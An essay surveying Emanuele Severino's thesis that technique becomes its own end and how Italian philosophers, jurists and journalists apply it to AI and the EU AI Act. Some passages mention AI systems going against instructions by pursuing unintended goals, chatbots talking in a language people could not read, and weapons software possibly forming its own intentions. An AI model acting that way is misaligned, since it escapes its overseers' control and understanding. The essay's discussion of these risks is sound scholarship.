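# Emanuele Severino's thesis on technique in the Italian debate about artificial intelligence

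## Severino's argument that technique becomes the end

Emanuele Severino (1929–2020) was an Italian philosopher who held that everything that exists is eternal, and that Western civilisation rests on the mistaken belief that things come out of nothing and return to it. He lost his chair at the Catholic University of Milan partly because he broke with Catholic metaphysics. He then taught for decades in Venice and, as Brino recounts in *Emanuele Severino* (2024), reached readers well outside the universities through his books and his articles in the newspaper *Corriere della Sera*. From the 1970s on, he argued that technique, which states, businesses and churches use as a means, becomes the end they serve. Italian philosophers, jurists and journalists now apply that thesis to artificial intelligence, but Severino built it on older cases, chiefly capitalism, Christianity and the Soviet Union.

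Severino uses "technique" (*tecnica*) to mean the whole organised capacity, guided by modern science, to produce and destroy things. English translators have used both "technics" and "technology". Pitari (2024), in *Emanuele Severino and the lógos of téchne*, describes it more broadly, as the way of thinking that interprets the world through our belief that we can transform it.

The Apparatus (*Apparato*) is technique as a working system, made up of science, technology and the institutions that keep them running. On this definition, it includes a power station, the university that trains the engineers and the bank that lends the money.

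Severino uses "nihilism" to mean the conviction that things are nothing. Anyone who thinks that a house was nothing before its builders began, and will be nothing after its demolition, is a nihilist in this sense, even if they are devout. Most people use the word for the collapse of traditional values, which Severino (2013), in *La potenza dell'errare*, treats as only a consequence of this older and better hidden conviction.

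### The inversion of means and end

People often say that technique is a neutral tool, good in good hands and bad in bad ones. Severino (2011), in *Technics, Nihilism, Truth*, the text of a lecture he gave in Moscow in 1998, calls this an illusion. The argument runs through rivalry:

1. The great powers of the West pursue different ends, and these ends exclude one another. A world organised for profit is not a Christian world. Yet all of these powers work through technique, the Church included, since a charity that reaches the poor of the whole planet cannot do without it.
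2. Because they are in conflict, each has to preserve and increase the power of the part of the Apparatus that it controls.
3. A power's own values can get in the way of that increase, as when a doctrine forbids a promising line of research. If the value does not yield, the power weakens the very tool with which it meant to win.
4. Technique has an end of its own, which is the unlimited growth of the capacity to achieve ends. As each power puts its original aim second to the strength of its tool, this growth becomes what all of them are working for.

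Severino claims that technique has an end of its own, whereas we normally think a tool's user decides what it is for. The Italian scholar Tarquini, who compares Severino with Günther Anders in *La tecnica e il destino dell'uomo*, quotes the key passage from Severino's *Il destino della tecnica* (1998). In the passage, economic, political, ethical and religious forces each aim at something specific. Technique aims at "the indefinite increase of the capacity to achieve ends" rather than at a specific end that excludes others. Religious, business and military leaders can therefore all want more of it without feeling, at first, that they have betrayed their own ends.

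Severino's main historical case is the Soviet Union. He argues that Marxist philosophy hampered the technological apparatus of state socialism far more than capitalism hampered its own. To survive, state socialism had to save this apparatus, which included a nuclear arsenal able to destroy the planet, and it gradually gave up socialism to do so. By 1998 the former Soviet republics were poor, yet they still ranked among the privileged countries because of that arsenal, and keeping it strong had become their goal. The case illustrates Severino's thesis clearly but is rather thin evidence for it, because he does not compare the two economies, and a historian could explain the same collapse by debt or nationalism without claiming that the means had become the end.

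Severino calls this pattern an "exchange of roles" and finds it throughout Western history, beginning before modern technique. People use money to buy goods, and later they trade goods to get more money, a reversal that Aristotle and later Marx described. Individuals set up a state to survive, and then find that they exist for the state. Technique is different because all these exchanges culminate in it. Because its end is unlimited power, the Apparatus cannot stop at national borders. Severino expects it to become a planetary "super-state" that subordinates governments and multinational trusts, and he took the joint dominance of the United States and the Soviet Union to be an early, immature version of it. He did not see the United Nations as a step in that direction, because its logic is still political.

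### When profit becomes a means

Severino moves from the claim that a power puts its tool first to the claim that the tool becomes its end, and this step is open to question. A power might put its tool first for as long as the struggle lasts and still keep its original goal. For example, an army that spends ten years arming for a war still has the war as its purpose.

Severino's reply depends on the claim that changing an action's end changes the action itself, even if it looks the same from outside. In *Capitalismo senza futuro*, Severino (2012) writes that a part of human life is not the same thing when it is the end of what people do as when it is the means. This gives "decline" (*tramonto*) a narrow sense in his books. The decline of capitalism need not abolish private profit or the kinds of work that go with it, but it does end the will, often unspoken, that profit should be the purpose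 of a group or of whole societies.

Take a firm that makes machine tools and earns ten million euros a year. Its owners keep six million and put four into new equipment, because they reckon that this split will bring them the most over time. Equipment is plainly the means: if a new production line would never pay for itself, they refuse to buy it. Then a rival starts to put nine of its ten million into equipment, and the firm has to follow. The owners now take home one million. They are unhappy about it, but nothing has been turned upside down yet. They spend the nine million for the sake of later profit, and they would gladly go back to four if the rival disappeared. (They could not go back to zero. Severino also points out that a means wears out by serving, so even a firm without competitors has to keep renewing its machines.)

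Now suppose this goes on for thirty years. The firm pays its investors just enough to stop them from selling and routinely spends the rest of its profit on equipment, whether or not anyone expects a return. Managers turn down a profitable product because it would slow development, and they say the firm needs profit to pay for the next generation of machines. The accounts still show revenue, costs and a surplus, but profit has become a means, as equipment was before, and is valued only as long as it serves development. By Severino's definition, this firm is no longer capitalist, though its owners may never notice. He expects the same change in whole societies. In the Moscow lecture, he describes a coming time when people make profits and promote democracy to increase the power of technique, and only for as long as those tools work.

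Capitalism had already reversed means and end once, when profit replaced goods as the purpose of production and goods became a means to profit. On Severino's account, technique is now replacing profit as the end in the same way.

But the example also shows the limit of the argument from rivalry. Rivalry moves the firm from four million to nine, but it does not make the owners stop caring whether they will ever see a return, and perhaps they never would. The definition supplies part of what is missing, since it is hard to keep calling a goal the highest if it gives way every time, with no end in sight. For the rest, Severino relies on a thesis about truth.

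### Why no truth can set technique a limit

In the lecture, Severino says that technique can become the highest end of the West only because truth fades. By truth he means what the Greeks called *episteme*, knowledge that stands above every event and that no event can shake. As long as people believe in such knowledge, they can also believe that certain ends are right and that technique must serve them. Truth could never be a means, because nobody can alter or replace it as they can a means.

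Severino argues that this truth was a remedy for terror. He says the Greeks were the first to think of birth as a passage out of absolute nothing and death as a return to it, and that an eternal order above all change made this terrifying thought bearable. He calls everything in that order "Immutables", including God and the eternal laws behind the West's institutions.

The remedy then defeats itself, because an eternal law and a real coming-to-be exclude each other. If the law governs everything, including what does not exist yet, it has already settled what those things can be. They then do not come out of nothing, because the law has already given that nothing a content. The West regards coming-to-be as the plainest fact there is, so it must reject the eternal law. According to Tarquini, Severino credits the poet Giacomo Leopardi, Nietzsche, and the Italian idealist Giovanni Gentile with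 drawing this conclusion.

One could object that a law may hold for future events without containing them. Arithmetic will hold for every purchase anyone makes next year without determining any of them. Severino answers that even this is too much, because a nothing that already has to obey a law is no longer nothing. I doubt this will satisfy everyone, but the argument depends on it.

If the argument works, no limit on action is absolute, and Christianity, democracy and capitalism keep only their practical power to impose themselves on one another. "Why should man not do what he can actually do?" Severino asks, and he thinks that nobody who believes in becoming can answer. In *Il tramonto della politica*, Severino (2017) therefore argues that the dominance of technique depends on how philosophy makes itself heard, since only philosophy can show that the old prohibitions have no final authority.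 He calls the eventual union of technique and philosophy "great politics" and states that the passage from political to techno-scientific management is inevitable. In a late essay, *On the Meaning of Technology's Domination* (2021), Severino complains that people discuss the growing presence of technology as if it might just as well not have happened, but he also finds the historical "necessity" of Hegelians and Marxists inconsistent.

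Severino makes two arguments, one about competition and one about truth, and a reader can accept either without the other. A Catholic who believes in natural law can grant that rivals will disregard every moral limit, but maintain that doing so is still wrong. Someone who thinks there are no eternal truths can accept that nothing in the nature of things forbids any use of technique, and still believe that governments could agree on a prohibition and keep to it.

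Severino would reject the division. He thinks people are in conflict in the first place because they see things, including themselves, as able to become something else. But others have divided his account in a similar way. Tarquini suggests that Severino's criticisms of the present remain as sharp, and may even become sharper, when separated from his doctrine that everything happens by necessity.

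### Severino thinks the whole process rests on an error

Severino holds that the belief underlying technique is false, so his argument is neither a celebration of technique nor a surrender to it. He calls this belief "Folly", and his example is a log on a fire. When we say that the wood becomes ash, we mean that the wood itself has become the ash, not just that there was wood and now there is ash. Severino argues that at the end of the fire, the wood is then ash, so something is what it is not. The Greeks made matters worse by adding that the wood has turned into nothing and the ash has come from nothing, so that there is a time at which a being is nothing.

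Severino also argues that nobody has ever seen a thing become nothing. When wood burns, we see unlit wood, then burning wood, then glowing wood, then ash. The wood leaves our sight as the sun does at dusk, and we add the idea that it has been annihilated. In his view, each of these states is eternal, and what we call becoming is only their entering and leaving view.

Most philosophers would say that some matter persists through the burning and changes form, and that saying wood becomes ash is not the same as saying wood is ash. Severino raises a simpler reply, that once the fire is out only the ash exists, but he moves quickly past it. His thesis about technique depends little on who is right. Severino pictures a circle drawn inside an infinitely larger one. The small circle is the Folly that people have always taken for the most obvious truth, and the forecast about technique holds inside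 it. The forecast depends on people believing that they can make and unmake things, whether or not they can, because that belief will eventually lead them to want the power to do so without limit.

For Severino, then, technique is the most consistent form of a very old mistake and is not to be admired. He rejects the distinction between good and bad power because he considers power itself an error. He also refuses to say what peoples ought to do, and describes only what they will come to want. He does not expect the dominance of technique to last. The happiness it offers rests on a science that deals only in hypotheses, so the people who enjoy it will always know that it could be an illusion, and he thinks this knowledge will become unbearable. People will then, he writes, abandon their faith in the will itself. This last prediction depends on his view that all things are eternal, and a reader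 who does not share that view has little reason to accept it.

### Heidegger and Anders

Severino wrote his degree thesis on Martin Heidegger and agreed with him that techno-science dominates the age, but they disagreed about how to escape it. Heidegger recommended letting beings be free instead of mastering them. According to Pitari (2022), in *Martin Heidegger and Emanuele Severino*, Severino thought this advice was still caught in technology. The Moscow lecture explains that Heidegger resists nihilism but still believes that things become other than they are, which Severino considers nihilism. Heidegger also separates being from particular things. Severino rejects this separation, so for him the log and the ash are as eternal as anything can be.

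Günther Anders (1902–1992), the German philosopher of the atomic age, comes closer to Severino on the inversion of means and ends. Anders wrote that means and ends have exchanged roles, and that making means has become the purpose of our existence. But he looked for the cause in machines and did not trace it back to Greek philosophy. In Tarquini's summary of his account, machines link up into one vast machine that needs people less and less, while people feel ashamed of being worse made than their own products. For Severino, human beings and technique are not opposed in this way, because the West has always understood man as the being that arranges means for ends, and technique is also the arranging of means for ends.

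Severino and Anders also date the decisive event differently. Severino traces it to Plato and Anders to the atomic bomb. According to an epigraph that Astone quotes in *Sulla tecnica* (2015), our destiny was politics in 1815, the economy in 1845 and technique in 1945. Anders thought only a nuclear war could end the rule of technique, yet he kept urging people to train their imagination until they could picture what their inventions might do. Tarquini finds these positions hard to reconcile. Severino was sure that the rule of technique would end, but he denied that free action exists, so in his view nobody can hasten that end.

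## Philosophers on whether AI is a tool or part of the Apparatus

On 12 May 2018, near the end of his life, the 89-year-old Severino spoke at a conference in Milan on artificial and natural intelligence with the British mathematical physicist Roger Penrose. Dotti and Scardigli described the event on the blog of the comedian and politician Beppe Grillo, and put the audience at about 800, most of them young. Fabio Scardigli, a physicist, was one of the event's organisers. He later edited the transcript as a chapter of Penrose, Severino and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence Versus Natural Intelligence* (2022), but in his introduction to the book he put the audience at more than 600.

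According to Dotti and Scardigli, Severino saw AI as part of the fundamental tendency of our time, a long delegation of fundamental knowledge to technique. By fundamental knowledge he meant philosophy, the search for truths that nobody could deny. He argued in Milan that science has given up that search. It starts from postulates that he called "faiths" and that scientists themselves regard as conventions. When two theories compete, the one that gives more power to transform the world wins. He compared science to prayer, which he said also sought power over the world, through an alliance with the sacred, but was less effective.

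### Building someone else's intelligence

Severino's main objection was to the idea of producing an intelligence at all. He followed Plato in defining production as whatever brings a thing from not being into being, and he believed that nothing ever passes from one to the other. This objection applies to a loaf of bread as much as to a computer program, so it is not specific to AI.

Severino also argued that a machine arranges means for ends, just as man does in the Western understanding of him, except that machines, for now, have no ends in view. The West had therefore already thought of human beings as machines, and of natural intelligence as artificial, before anyone built a computer. Morning Future, an online magazine that also covered the conference, quotes Severino on the belief that the world, and with it man and intelligence, "can be entirely manipulated". If he is right, calling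 AI a tool does not settle much, because we already think of its users in the same terms.

Severino thought that one thing cannot be produced, the "manifestation of the world". He meant the appearing of everything that appears, past, present and future, which he considered the primary form of consciousness. Its producer would have to stand outside everything that appears, and so would be unknown. This probably explains the remark, which Dotti and Scardigli connect with alienation but do not explain, that the intelligence people want to build "is always someone else's intelligence, not ours". An engineer can study how a translator works and write a program that does the same job, but this copies intelligence as it looks from the outside. The program does not include the engineer's own awareness, in which both the translator and the program appear.

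Severino argued in his books that technique as a whole is becoming the end that states and companies serve. He does not make this argument about AI specifically in any of these accounts. People who apply it to AI are extending it, which is natural because he placed AI within the same tendency.

### Penrose on understanding and misuse

Penrose also denied that computers are intelligent. He argued that intelligence requires understanding, that understanding requires awareness, and that neither comes from following rules. As one example, he used chess positions in which a human player understands what a barrier of pawns does, while a computer only calculates. As another, he used the fact that no algorithm can tell, for every possible set of shapes made of joined squares, whether copies of them will cover a plane without gaps. The tiling example supports his argument less than it seems to, because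 no mathematician has a method for every case either.

Penrose therefore looks for something in physics that no computer can reproduce, and he settles on the collapse of the wave function, when a quantum system takes on one definite state. With the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, he suggests that consciousness arises from such collapses in microtubules, tiny structures inside neurons. If so, many animals are conscious too, and someone could in principle build a conscious device out of the right physical elements. Severino replied that anyone who looks for the place where consciousness resides is treating it as one thing among others. He therefore rules out consciousness in any machine, while Penrose rules it out only in computers like ours.

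Penrose said we should worry that human abuse of computing will create dangers that are hard to foresee and avoid, not that AI devices will take over. Scardigli notes that Stephen Hawking, who had worked with Penrose, held the opposite view. Penrose's reassurance depends on the assumption that a system must understand what it is doing before it can get out of control. This seems wrong, since a chess program understands nothing by his standard and still beats every human player.

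Dotti and Scardigli restate Penrose's warning, writing that human intelligence might give up its own ends and submit to a technoscience that keeps renewing itself as a "system of means without end". This sounds much more like Severino than Penrose, who worried about people misusing a tool.

Penrose and Severino disagreed most sharply about what science is for. Penrose said that science tries to find out what is true, that technology puts the results to use, and that moral questions arise only with the use. "I am not looking for power," he told Severino, and Scardigli sides with him. Penrose's own career supports this, since he won the 2020 Nobel Prize for a 1965 theorem about singularities in black holes, which physicists accepted for reasons that had nothing to do with power. AI is a harder case for him because researchers learn what a large model can do by building it, and the model they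 study is often the one a company sells. Little of the science can therefore be separated from the technology.

### Whether machines need people

In *La questione della tecnica al tempo dell’intelligenza artificiale*, Ferro considers Severino alongside Heidegger and asks how far they can help us understand digital technology. She agrees with them that technique is more than a collection of means and that we cannot conceive of human beings without it. But she thinks they try to speak about technique from the outside, which nobody can do if technique belongs to human nature.

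She also objects that Heidegger and Severino offer only changes of outlook as remedies. Heidegger turns to poetry and Severino to the thought that even the most trivial thing is eternal, but neither explains what to do about a particular technology. For that she goes to Hans Jonas, the German-born philosopher who held that when we are unsure where our actions will lead, we should give the bad forecast priority over the good one. Her objection would probably not have troubled Severino, since he refused to say what peoples ought to do.

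Ferro uses the philosopher Luciano Floridi's classification of technologies to describe what is new about digital technology. An axe stands between a person and nature, and a screwdriver stands between a person and another piece of technology, the screw. Digital technologies mostly stand between one technology and another, while the user looks on and benefits. On 17 January 2024, Ferro asked the free version of ChatGPT, then GPT-3.5, to translate "Oggi è una bella giornata" ("Today is a beautiful day") and explain how it had done so. It first listed each word with its English equivalent. When she questioned it further, it described neural language models and training on large amounts of text.

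Ferro infers from a conversation with a chatbot that people do not intervene at every stage of its operation, whereas they do with an axe, and that human control over the development of new technologies is declining. The first claim is correct, but the conversation is poor evidence for it, because a chatbot's description of its own workings is generated text rather than a record of what happened inside it.

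She does not think that machines are fully autonomous. People supply the electricity, build and train the systems, and provide the data. If we cut the power, she points out, we would survive, but our devices would run only until their batteries were flat. She judged a future in which machines do all our manual and intellectual work still very far off, though GPT-3.5 was far weaker than the systems of 2026. The danger she takes most seriously is environmental. She thinks machines could threaten our existence because of what it takes to maintain them, rather than because of what they do. Servers use more and more electricity and water, and worn-out hardware is hard to dispose of.

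These objections do not refute Severino's thesis. The Apparatus includes the people who run it, so the fact that it would stop without them does not count against the thesis. A bank would fail if all its customers withdrew their money on the same morning, but that does not give any one customer control of it. The harder question is whether anyone who could cut the power would be willing to do so while their rivals kept theirs on.

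Ferro herself thinks people and their devices are too closely interwoven for the devices to be called tools. She borrows the idea of "flesh" from the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty. Flesh is an element that the perceiver and the thing perceived share, and she argues that there is no sharp boundary between a hand and its smartphone. Even when she isn't holding her phone, the images and videos of dogs she has seen on it affect how she sees and responds to her own dogs. She also follows the Italian writer Giuseppe O. Longo, who describes a human-machine "symbiont" that struggles because its technology evolves faster than its biology. On this view, AI is hard to picture as an Apparatus that rules over us, since we are part of whatever does the ruling. Severino could accept that much, because he too denied that human beings and technique are opposed.

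### Severino's heirs in 2026

The Centro Casa Severino and the city council of Brescia, Severino's home city, held a conference there on his philosophical legacy on 4 and 5 December 2026. Leonardo Messinese, of the Pontifical Lateran University, and Umberto Galimberti were scheduled to speak on the first evening. The speakers for the second day included Salvatore Natoli, Massimo Donà and the psychologist Ines Testoni, who had also spoken in Milan in 2018.

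*La lezione di Severino*, an extract from Messinese's talk that the local newspaper printed on 29 November, is about why Severino has left a "plural legacy", and does not discuss technique or AI. Some heirs want to hand the doctrine on intact and clear up misunderstandings of it. Others use it as a starting point for going elsewhere. A third group reworks its central theory of truth, either to bring it into current debates or to draw new consequences from it. Messinese suggests that they differ because Severino's own thought contained more than one way of developing its main themes.

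Philosophers who write about AI have also taken up Severino's thought in different ways. Testoni, his former student, stays close to his doctrine of eternal beings. Her essay in the book of the Milan conference opens with a 2017 experiment in which Facebook researchers trained two programs to converse in English and then let them talk to each other. Chen (2024), in a review of the book, reports that the programs communicated in a language people could not understand, and that Testoni connects this with secularisation and the success of technoscience. The experiment shows that a program can do something its developers did not plan. Its connection to secularisation is much harder to see, since the same thing could presumably have happened if the researchers had been religious.

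Galimberti studied under Severino, later taught alongside him in Venice, and remained close to him for sixty years, but his work took a different direction. In *Galimberti*, a Giornale di Brescia interview of 3 December 2026, he says he never looked for a contradiction in Severino's system, because that would be like complaining that one of Van Gogh's sunflowers is not the same yellow as the others. He turned instead to problems that people feel in their own lives. In Severino's ontological view, he says, technique takes to its extreme the Western conviction that things are born, grow and die. Galimberti studies its effects on people and thinks it has turned them into functionaries of apparatuses, who carry out the actions the system prescribes.

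When the interviewer asked whether AI takes this further, Galimberti predicted that AI will lead us to give up our natural intelligence. He said many people have already stopped studying because a click gives them the answer, although it takes an education to ask AI the right questions. He also predicted that AI will cause unemployment on an "oceanic" scale, and complained that nobody is taking responsibility for it.

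Neither of Galimberti's predictions requires Severino's metaphysics. One could test the first by comparing students who rely on chatbots with students who do not, and the result would be the same whether or not Severino is right that all things are eternal. The second depends on which jobs machines can do, how much the machines cost, and whether new jobs replace the old ones, so even a follower of Severino can think Galimberti's fear of unemployment exaggerated. Galimberti gives no figures for either prediction in the interview.

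Mass unemployment also fits poorly with his picture of the functionary, who at least has a job. Elsewhere in the interview, he describes an economy that has to use things up as fast as possible to keep production going and people employed. He calls this economy nihilist because it reduces things to nothing, which is close to Severino's vocabulary. But people without wages buy less, so AI on the scale he predicts would threaten this cycle instead of completing it.

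### An intelligence that obeys

In *Lezione sull'intelligenza artificiale* (2025), Massimo Cacciari, a philosopher and former mayor of Venice, argues that AI is becoming the model for all human work. He predicts that people who want to keep their jobs will have to work as AI does, and that the rest will become superfluous. His argument offers a way to connect the functionary with the unemployed. Cacciari does not mention Severino in this lecture, but he deals with the same question of means and ends.

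Cacciari reaches this conclusion by asking what AI lacks. He says that being free means being conscious of oneself as a unique individual, whom no definite set of causes could explain. An AI system is a product with known makers, so it could at most be conscious of having been made. Besides, nobody would spend billions to create a free machine. Companies want an intelligence that is at their disposal and cannot refuse. It is efficient because it pursues its task without distraction and with no purpose beyond it. Cacciari expects employers to want the same from people.

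This resembles Severino's inversion of means and end, except that Cacciari's machine has no end beyond its task, which someone still sets. Severino argues that technique has an end of its own and that the people who set the tasks come to serve it.

Cacciari calls his argument about freedom logically insurmountable, but it does not establish that AI will obey. Companies do not always get what they want from a machine. A machine with no sense of being a unique individual can still go against its instructions by pursuing the wrong goal, or by pursuing the right one in a way nobody intended. Cacciari himself accepts that AI may come to evolve autonomously.

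Cacciari also thinks that people still have a choice. He finds it ridiculous to demonise technique, and sees no logical reason why AI could not free us from all work that does not express who we are. He says we may still have time to react, but that all the great powers seem intent on the other course. He does not explain why they all make the same choice. Severino's argument from rivalry would explain it, but Severino also thought the outcome was inevitable. Cacciari could not accept that and still tell his audience that they stand at a crossroads.

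## Jurists and journalists on whether AI can be limited

When Cacciari describes a crossroads, he assumes that people can still decide what technique is for. Severino had debated this a quarter of a century earlier with the private-law jurist Natalino Irti, on 8 February 2000, at a conference in Catania convened by the jurist Pietro Barcellona. They argued over whether law can regulate technique or technique itself becomes the rule. Irti and Severino's *Dialogo su diritto e tecnica* (2001) contains that exchange, a second round of replies, and a postscript in which Irti answers two other jurists, Luigi Mengoni and Bruno Romano.

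### Law as a rival power

Irti argues, without appealing to natural law, that modern law rests on procedures that can accommodate any content. For example, a parliament can validly pass a statute one year and repeal it the next. He concedes to Severino that no limit is absolute, and argues only that people can still set limits of their own.

Irti's best argument comes from his work on economic law. In *Diritto del mercato*, he describes the market as artificial rather than natural. Political decisions, put into law, can make an economy a market economy, a collectivist one or a mixture, and later decisions can change its form. The reasoning extends easily to AI. A company can build a large model only because it can own chips, enforce contracts with its suppliers and raise money from shareholders who are not liable for its debts. Legislators created these arrangements and could attach conditions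 to them.

In an article for *Corriere della Sera*, which the Fondazione Bassetti quotes at length, Irti describes law and politics as a power in their own right, able to compete with science and finance for control of the world. He does not reduce technique to a mere tool. He pictures several wills to power, each sometimes winning and sometimes losing, and he thinks nobody can foresee the outcome. Severino, by contrast, sees only one such power and thinks nothing can escape it.

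Irti's example comes from the memoirs of Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister. At the Nuremberg trial, Admiral Karl Dönitz submitted a statement by the American admiral Chester Nimitz, which showed that the United States had also waged indiscriminate submarine warfare in the Pacific. The judges did not base Dönitz's sentence on breaches of the law of submarine warfare. Speer concluded that aircraft and better methods of detection had overwhelmed a legal rule. New equipment was only part of the reason. The rule was also hard to apply to one side once both had broken it. Rivalry had weakened the rule, which is how Severino would expect a limit to fail. Irti meant the case as a warning and left open whether jurists can still prescribe how far technique may develop.

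In *La tecnica come destino* (2026), the legal historian Paolo Cappellini quotes passages of the dialogue that contain Severino's reply. Severino regards law as another form of will and holds that, like capitalism, it is destined to turn from an end into a means of technique. In his view, the legal system already belongs to the Apparatus, and its rules increasingly resemble the ones scientists use to establish knowledge and industry uses to apply it.

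The argument from rivalry strengthens this reply, because a ban depends on the power of the state that enforces it. If a parliament forbids a promising line of AI research and a hostile neighbour pulls far ahead by allowing it, the parliament may have to lift the ban to keep its power to make laws.

Severino described the result with a term from the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen. In Kelsen's theory, every legal rule takes its validity from a higher one, as a parking rule does from a statute and a statute from the constitution. The chain ends in a *Grundnorm*, or basic norm, which jurists presuppose. Severino claimed that the will to increase power without limit is destined to become this norm. He presented this outcome as necessary, not as something he recommended.

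Irti objected that Severino had put technique in God's place. People once inferred God's will from the facts of nature, and Irti argued that Severino likewise inferred a will to endless growth from the facts of technique. He called this "techno-theology". A purely procedural norm can take any content, but Severino's norm must exclude ends that hold technique back. Severino did not resist the comparison, replying that as long as people deceive themselves that they are using the Apparatus, the omnipotence of technique inevitably replaces that of God.

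Irti still found a weakness in Severino's thesis. Technique is supposed to exclude nobody's ends, but it excludes the end of slowing technique down. People who want to slow it down have no illusions about the Apparatus, and some of them write laws. Severino can answer that they will lose because their rivals will not slow down, but this forecast of how states will behave could be wrong.

Mengoni thought that Severino's thesis had already turned out wrong. *Razionalità della tecnica e irrazionalità della produzione giuridica nel mercato capitalistico dell'informazione* (Colaiori, 2022) reports that he thought politics, and the law that expresses it, had weakened technique.

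### Why law comes late

Colaiori, who wrote shortly before the release of ChatGPT, is less confident than Mengoni. She argues that legislators write rules for a technology only after engineers have built it, and that courts then need more time to work out what the rules mean in particular cases. She calls this delay "a-synchronicity" and concludes that rules about technique are always precarious.

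Legislators can make a rule last longer by writing it around what a technology does, without naming a particular technology. Italy's 2003 code on electronic communications adopts a version of this principle, known as technological neutrality. Such a rule stays in force when a better device appears, but it is vaguer than one written for a specific device. Colaiori thinks this fits Severino's account perfectly, because the rule lasts by accommodating whatever engineers produce next.

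Colaiori applies the dialogue to "predictive justice", software that estimates how a court would decide a case. Its output can pass for a judgment, but she considers it only an announcement, because the software starts from data that nobody has critically re-examined. People who rely on it give up their freedom to decide and are relieved of responsibility. She compares this to a new social contract, in which individuals agree among themselves to hand power to technique in return for having all their needs met. Her warning is fair for judges who defer to software, but the comparison with a contract is less convincing, since a defendant whose judge consults such a program usually hasn't agreed to anything.

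Colaiori thinks the gap between technique and law could plausibly be narrowed by slowing technique to nearer the pace of law. Severino would object that a country that makes its own companies wait for the courts gives foreign companies a head start.

Cappellini takes up Colaiori's problem but sees some strength in the law's coming late to new technology. His model is a 1913 essay on electricity by the jurist Francesco Carnelutti. The German jurist Regelsberger had argued that a person could steal gas, because scientists classed it as a body, but not electricity, because they classed it as a force. Carnelutti thought jurists should leave such questions to physicists. Since law deals with relations between people, jurists needed to know only that a supplier provides energy and a customer uses it. Carnelutti accepted that legal concepts must follow technical progress, but wanted jurists to follow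 it at their own pace and in their own terms.

A court could treat AI in the same way. It can decide who should pay for harm caused by a chatbot's bad advice without settling Penrose's question of whether a computer can understand anything.

Cappellini calls this ability to hold back a "braking power", and he fears that jurists are losing it as technique becomes the supreme norm. His main AI example is Alexander Karp, who runs the American software company Palantir. Karp admits that putting ever more autonomous software into weapons is risky, and that such programs might even develop intentions of their own. But he rejects a halt because he expects AI weapons to determine the balance of power in this century. Cappellini reads this as the familiar thesis that nobody can limit technique, now used to defend one side's political dominance.

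Karp's reasoning is close to Severino's argument from rivalry, but Karp still gives the weapons a purpose, the defence of the West. Severino would expect that purpose to become, in time, a reason for building better weapons. Cappellini concentrates on the people who own the technology. He quotes the economist Maximilian Kasy, who places the real conflict between those who control the machines and everyone else. This view is much closer to Irti's than to Severino's, because if Kasy is right, somebody does control the machines, and a parliament or a court could at least try to bind them.

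Cappellini takes his remedy from the jurist Stefano Rodotà, who called for a right of *habeas data*. Just as *habeas corpus* protects people from arbitrary detention, this right would protect their "electronic body", the scattered data from which companies and public authorities build profiles of them. Cappellini imagines a digital Magna Carta, but concedes that it will be hard to get the technology magnates to negotiate. He remarks that in 1215 there were "more than convincing" arguments available, by which he presumably means the barons' swords, but he does not say what could replace them.

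### Legal writing without Severino

Few Italian jurists who write about AI draw on Severino. Franzese and Recanati (2026), in *Il diritto nell'epoca degli algoritmi*, explain that Italian authors have mostly asked either how far legal reasoning can be formalised and left to computers or how to regulate the technology. Neither question requires a theory of where technique as a whole is going. Jurists who want such a theory often find it elsewhere. Volpi (2025), in *Normatività giuridica e intelligenza artificiale*, asks whether AI could bring about the end of law, a question very close to Severino's concerns, but relies on the British theorists Roger Brownsword and William Lucy.

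Irti's influence has lasted better, though later writers sometimes alter his ideas. Sterpa, de Vivo and Capasso (2023), in *L'ordine giuridico dell'algoritmo*, extend his idea of a "legal order of the market" to algorithms. They credit him with seeing that a global market regulates itself and the people in it, while public institutions lose control. That is nearly the reverse of his claim that political decisions give the market its form. They also want AI to remain a means under human control, like a much more developed plough, yet describe it as a new environment that regulates people. These two descriptions are hard to reconcile, because it is harder to leave an environment than to put down a tool.

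Bruno Romano, who had taken part in the original debate, later wrote a book on AI and the will. According to its preface, *L'IA nuovo guardiano della legge*, he treats intelligent devices as means, not ends, and holds that law reveals the limits of AI's power, because a judge must weigh a person's intentions, which belong to an inner life that no algorithm can capture. Severino could accept all of this without changing his forecast, since states might hand judgments over to machines because they are faster and cheaper, even if they judge badly.

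### The AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the obvious test case for the dispute between Cappellini and Colaiori. Applying their arguments to it goes beyond what either says, because Cappellini does not discuss the Act and Colaiori wrote before the EU adopted it.

The Act sorts AI systems by risk. As Maffei (2026) explains in *L'AI Act e il sistema giustizia*, it bans some practices outright, allows high-risk systems under strict conditions, requires chatbots to make clear that they are machines, and leaves most other systems largely free of restrictions. The banned practices include using only a profile or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. Systems that help judges interpret facts and law count as high-risk, and a human being must make the final decision. An Italian law of September 2025 likewise reserves for the judge every decision on interpreting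 the law and assessing evidence.

Irti could point to the bans as political decisions about what technique may do. Police might find crime prediction useful, and companies could certainly sell it to them, but European legislators have banned this form of it because it conflicts with fundamental rights. The rules on judges also address part of Colaiori's worry, at least on paper, because they prevent a prediction from officially becoming a verdict, though they cannot guarantee that a busy judge will disagree with the software.

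Severino's followers would look at how much the Act leaves alone. It aims, among other things, to promote innovation and improve the internal market, and it regulates the terms on which companies may sell and use high-risk systems. It does not cover AI used exclusively for military purposes, although Karp appeals to military rivalry. Its definition of an AI system also illustrates Colaiori's point about neutrality. The drafters made it broad enough to cover systems with varying degrees of autonomy, and Maffei cites another jurist, De Robbio, who finds it so generic that it is practically unusable.

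Maffei also notes that the Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but that proposals to amend and simplify it were already under discussion before then. Colaiori could cite this as an example of precarious law. It is weaker evidence for Severino's thesis, since legislators amend statutes for many reasons, including bad drafting. The thesis would gain more support if the EU gave up the bans themselves because they had begun to reduce its power.

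### Bignotti on conscience and limits

In September 2026, Severino's local newspaper took up the question in its opinion pages. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, announced his resignation on 9 September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from very large amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build self-improving superintelligence.

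Four days later, Sara Bignotti responded in a column for the Giornale di Brescia, *Una nuova obiezione di coscienza per salvare l’umanità dall’AI*. She recalled that Severino, long before these warnings, had described the reversal of means into end as an "inclined plane". She thinks the direction is now obvious enough to make researchers give up, while commercial competition already seems to have escaped political control. Her point about competition is a fair use of the argument from rivalry. Her term for the outcome, "techno-capitalism", is less accurate, because Severino expected technique to displace capitalism, not merge with it.

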